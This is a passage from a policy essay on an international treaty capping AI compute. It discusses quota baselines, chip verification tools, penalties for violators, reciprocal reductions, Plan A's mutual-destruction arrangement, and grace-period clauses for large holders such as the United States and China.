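| Baseline | Claim with normal growth | Claim with extra buying | Gain from extra buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings a year from now | 2.6 million | 4.0 million | 54% |
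| Average of last year, today and a year from now | 1.3 million | 1.8 million | 35% |
| Holdings a year from now, up to double today's | 2.0 million | 2.0 million | none |
| Holdings a year ago | 385,000 | 385,000 | none |

Multi-year averages work well in industries that change slowly but help much less for computing power, because the final year supplies about two-thirds of the total even with normal growth. A limit on claims removes the gain for a country already growing fast, but gives a slower one a reason to buy until it reaches the limit.

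Basing quotas on holdings at a past date completely prevents stockpiling, provided that nobody guessed the date, but those holdings can be badly out of date. The Kyoto Protocol let Russia emit as much as it had in 1990, although its emissions had since fallen by about a third with the collapse of the Soviet economy. This left Russia with billions of tonnes of spare allowances that it had done almost nothing to earn. With compute, an old date would usually make quotas too low instead, and countries that had built their data centres recently would face enormous cuts. The best compromise is probably the day governments announce the talks, with a limited extra claim for chips that buyers have already paid for.

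Governments would then have to declare their holdings, and some do not know what they have. Plan A co-author Daniel Kokotajlo makes this point about smuggled chips in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He says a deal depends less on the United States knowing where China's chips are than on China knowing, because China can then show them to inspectors. Chinese companies would have little reason to report smuggled chips if they were then punished or had the chips confiscated. An amnesty for chips declared by a fixed date would make the baseline more accurate, though the US government would dislike rewarding people who broke its export rules.

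### What inspectors can check now

A quota on holdings is easier to check than a rule about how chips are used, because inspectors mainly have to count chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 possible tools by how close they are to working. The table lists those most relevant to a quota.

| Readiness | Tools |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Site inspections, cloud companies' billing records, rough monitoring of electricity use, analysis of customs data |
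| Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers, software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant meters inside chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that begin a large training run only if several governments approve |

Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty needs most are also the least mature. Meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely enough. Even the minimum, five and a half years, is longer than a five-year reduction in holdings. A cap could also slow the spread of meters by reducing the number of new chips. At recent growth rates, chips less than a year old provide 62% of the world's compute. Under a constant cap, with a fifth of chips wearing out each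 year, replacing that share would take more than four years.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) is more hopeful, finding that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One approach is to install special-purpose monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust, where inspectors could check confidential work without seeing its contents. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* is also hopeful, and estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A is one to two years away. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports no consensus on whether verification hardware could work between rival states. The most optimistic experts expect it to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

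Inspectors should be able to count declared chips before this disagreement is settled, by visiting the sites and comparing what they find with sales records. Proving that a country has no other chips is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into controlling the chips inside monitored sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They consider the first two manageable, because authorities can cut the power to a monitored site and only a few factories make advanced chips. They expect enforcement to fail first at finding hidden chips. Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a named company. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, but that about a million chips might stay unaccounted for. If a government were concealing chips, inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

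Plan A estimates, more optimistically, that authorities could find 98.5% of existing chips. Out of 20 million, that would still leave 300,000 missing.

Errors of this size would matter more as the cuts went deeper. A hidden million would add only 7% to America's present 14 million, but it would more than double the 840,000 that the United States could keep under equal shares per person. Kokotajlo argues that a small secret project could not keep up with large open ones. If a hidden cluster could reach superintelligence within two years, he reasons, the biggest declared data centres could do so in much less time, probably a few months. This is less reassuring under a strict cap than in Plan A, where declared compute keeps growing, because the cap would shrink the projects that are meant to stay ahead.

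Negotiators may leave out whatever they cannot check. The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty, for example, did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive verification (War on the Rocks). A compute treaty could similarly start with large data centres, which Kokotajlo estimates contain about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress. Countries can also prepare before there is a treaty, and IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

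### Deducting from the next quota

The mildest real penalty is a smaller quota in the next period. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit for 2008–12 had to give up 1.3 tonnes of its next allowance for every excess tonne. It also had to submit a plan for returning to compliance and could not sell allowances in the meantime.

The system worked fairly well against smaller countries. Its enforcement body suspended Greece, Bulgaria and Romania from emissions trading because of faults in their emissions records, and readmitted them after they corrected the faults. Enforcement was harder against Canada, which had promised to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level but saw them rise well above it. In December 2011 Canada gave notice that it was leaving, and its withdrawal took effect a year later, two weeks before the period ended. By leaving, it avoided buying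 the allowances it needed to comply, which the government said would have cost about C$14 billion. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but refused targets for the second period, so they would have had no second-period allowances from which to deduct a penalty.

Copying the factor of 1.3 would be a mistake if the compute cap were growing. Suppose a country exceeds its quota by 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of a 20 million cap, and gives up 1.3 million five years later. If the cap has grown 25% a year, 1.3 million is only about 2% of the new total, so the country gives up less than half the share it gained. Calculating the amount owed as a share of the cap and collecting it within months would fix this.

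If the United States had a quota of 840,000 and exceeded it by more than about 650,000, the deduction would cancel its entire next quota. A small country might accept a deduction to keep its access to chips, but the United States or China would accept one only if it still preferred staying in the treaty to leaving.

### Withholding chips, votes and trade

Refusing to sell new chips would hurt almost any country, because so few can make their own. It would work only partly against China, which has Huawei's chips and a history of smuggling in foreign ones. Using it against the United States would require Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to cut off a country they rely on for their security. The effect would also be slow. If a fifth of its chips wore out each year, the United States would still have about 11 million chips after a year without new supply.

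Losing a vote matters even less to a powerful country. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons. The United States lost its vote in UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 2013 because it had stopped paying its dues, and did not regain it for a decade. Even this penalty might be impossible to impose under a compute treaty. Under MIRI's draft, the governing council acts by consensus and would initially consist of the United States and China, so it could not penalise either without that country's agreement. Barring the accused country from voting would solve this in principle, but both governments would first have to accept that rule.

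The effectiveness of trade measures depends on who imposes them. In 2013 the World Trade Organization authorised Antigua and Barbuda to retaliate against American restrictions on online gambling, up to a limit of $21 million a year. The United States did not give way, and a decade later Antigua had still not retaliated. China has far more leverage. After it restricted rare earth exports in 2025, the United States suspended one of its own export rules as part of a truce. The two largest holders could therefore hurt each other through trade, and the European Union could probably hurt either of them. But all three already use tariffs and export restrictions in other disputes, so governments might soon bargain over the penalty for breaking a compute treaty as part of a general trade negotiation.

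### Disabling hardware

Switching off a violator's chips would work much faster. Ansari describes a licensing scheme in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. The licensing authority could decline to renew a violator's licences, so inspectors would not have to seize any chips.

Ansari expects many states to object to one party having the power to disable chips, and T20 Brasil already objects. American companies design most AI chips, so the United States would probably be able to disable Nigeria's chips long before anyone could disable America's. Requiring several governments to approve each shutdown would be fairer, but a large holder would want a veto over any decision about its own chips.

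MIRI's draft goes further and permits sabotage or military strikes as a last resort against countries that try to build superintelligence. Striking a data centre in a small country would be dangerous, but striking American or Chinese territory could start a nuclear war. The threat is therefore believable only if the attacker fears something about as bad, and no one would carry it out over a country holding 5% too many chips.

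### Making each cut depend on the others

Since outsiders can do little to punish the United States or China, a treaty could limit how much either risks by complying. Each of the two would make its next reduction only after inspectors confirmed that others had taken a promised step. If the United States went from 14 million H100-equivalents to 840,000 in ten equal steps, each step would remove about 1.3 million. If China refused to open its data centres after one of these steps, the United States could stop, having made an unreciprocated cut of 1.3 million rather than 13 million.

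Countries with few chips have no reductions to offer, but they can help in other ways. Malaysia and Singapore could register every chip that enters either country and stop illegal resale. Any country could admit inspectors and ban large training runs on its territory. In exchange, each American reduction could release a fixed number of permits to countries below their quotas, which would give them a direct interest in keeping the process going.

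The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked in a similar way at first. Iran removed centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. Once inspectors had confirmed this in January 2016, the United States and others lifted sanctions. But the United States left the deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. A year later, Iran began to exceed them. Verification had allowed the exchange to start but could not stop the stronger party from leaving. Iran could respond because it had kept the ability to enrich uranium, whereas a country that had never owned many chips would have no comparable response.

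Reciprocal steps can also cause deadlock, because each side can say that the other has not quite finished. Three rules would reduce the danger:

- Inspectors should certify each step against a number, such as chips counted or sites opened, so that governments have less to argue about.
- A missed step should pause the next reduction for a fixed time, such as six months, and should never lift the limit on large training runs.
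- Only the largest holders' steps should be able to pause American or Chinese reductions. Otherwise any of more than 190 countries could stop the process.

These rules make small breaches less tempting and give both incumbents a reason to keep complying. They would not restrain an incumbent that had decided it was better off without the treaty.

### Plan A's mutual vulnerability

Plan A is meant to restrain even that incumbent. The United States and China would each make their new data centres easy for the other to destroy, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. Kokotajlo describes two methods and suggests using both. New American chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from China, and new Chinese chips would likewise need a code from the United States. Each country would also build its new data centres abroad, for example the United States in Mongolia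 and China in Canada. A rival could seize or destroy them there with less risk of a wider war than if it fired missiles at sites near Washington.

The purpose is to undo the growth in compute if the deal collapses. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a broadly sympathetic critique of the plan, explains the danger. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 while governments hold back improvements in software. Forethought calculates from the AI Futures Project's own figures that if governments then returned to racing, an intelligence explosion would run 25 times faster, so one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks.

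Forethought worries most that nobody would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects a devastating response. Here, a country that punishes a violation by destroying its rival's data centres expects to lose its own, so the same fear would discourage enforcement. The losses would also extend far beyond data centres, because a violator with intact chip factories and robots could rebuild quickly. Forethought argues that by the late 2030s, a government would have to accept the destruction of most of its physical economy to enforce the deal.

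Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge but considers this an advantage, because governments would then use the threat only to stop something worse. He argues that if the United States began an intelligence explosion and other countries chose not to respond, they must have judged the danger fairly low. They might be wrong, and he calls bad judgement by regulators the number one concern with the plan. But he thinks several slower years with open research would still leave the world safer than it is now.

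Other critics fear that governments would destroy compute for unrelated reasons. In the comments on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, its author imagines China deciding that its economy depends less on AI chips than America's does, and destroying both countries' compute to get ahead. An unstable American president might also do the same during an unrelated dispute. Kokotajlo again replies that the economic damage would deter this, since no sensible leader would wreck their own economy over a tariff.

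That answer assumes both sides would lose about equally, but they might not. Forethought notes that countries in Plan A also keep some compute in protected storage, at about the level they had before the deal. By 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. If they destroyed everything outside storage, the United States would have 80% of what was left and China 8%. China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth of it, so an American president who cared mainly about staying ahead of China might not find the threat so frightening.

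Each side might also try to act first. A government that suspected a secret project might start its own to avoid being overtaken, and a violator might prepare to destroy its rival's data centres as soon as the rival discovered the breach. Nuclear powers have radar that can detect a missile launch, but according to the critique, an alarm about AI might depend on a panel of experts who often disagree. Forethought warns that even a few days of deliberation could be too long. Plan A proposes publishing research logs in real time so that rival companies and foreign governments can spot dangerous work at once. This should help with declared data centres, but experts could still interpret the same logs differently.

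In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A treats the host countries, Canada and Mongolia, as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. He also argues that making data centres vulnerable does not necessarily make the situation stable. Kokotajlo replies that the plan does not depend on those two countries. He thinks others would volunteer in return for money, part ownership or a say in how AI develops.

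Mutual destruction has a more basic weakness as a way to enforce quotas, because it would return the world to roughly the pre-deal distribution, in which the United States had most of the compute. An incumbent refusing to reduce its share would have little reason to fear that outcome. Kokotajlo also says that governments would handle less frightening disputes through ordinary diplomacy, so a moderate breach of a quota would lead only to weaker penalties such as tariffs.

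A constant global cap would make the threat much less necessary, because there would be far less new compute to destroy. Forethought leans towards a similar plan, in which governments stop building data centres and let software improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but warns that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also wants spare compute in case the safest AI designs are much less efficient.

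### Grace period or permanent exemption

Because the penalties are so weak, some leniency towards large holders is unavoidable during the transition. Countries waiting for their share need to know whether that leniency will end.

Rich countries have sometimes given up a temporary privilege on time. When eight central and eastern European countries joined the EU in 2004, existing members could restrict workers from those countries for two years. They could extend the restrictions for three more years by giving notice, and for a final two only if their labour markets faced serious disruption. Germany and Austria used all seven years, then opened their labour markets in May 2011 as the treaty required. EU lawmakers, by contrast, have kept extending free carbon permits that were also supposed to be temporary. Germany and Austria could not extend their restrictions in the same way, because the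 accession treaty set the final date and changing it would have required every member's consent. They were also subject to a common court, which a compute treaty would probably lack.

Several clauses would help to keep a grace period from becoming an exemption:

- **Automatic expiry.** Permission to run surplus chips should end on a fixed date unless members vote to extend it, and the country that wants the extension should have no vote. If extending requires a decision and ending does not, delay works against the incumbent.
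- **Yearly ceilings.** A single target in year ten lets a government do nothing for nine years. With yearly ceilings, other countries would find out in the first year or two whether the incumbent meant to comply, while they could still hold back their own concessions.
- **Limits on use.** The ban on the largest training runs should apply from the first day, even while incumbents keep surplus chips.
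- **A rising fee.** Incumbents should pay for every hour they run a surplus chip, and the money should go to countries below their quotas. Even ten cents an hour would cost the United States about $12 billion in the first year if it had to pay for everything above an equal share per person.
- **Conditions for leaving.** MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, during which a departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Nobody could force the United States to do this, but a large deposit held abroad would at least make leaving expensive.

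American and Chinese negotiators would probably accept the limits on use most readily, because those would restrain both countries equally. They would resist automatic expiry of their exemption much more strongly. If they insisted on a power to extend their own deadlines, other countries should treat the exemption as permanent and ask for compensation before signing.
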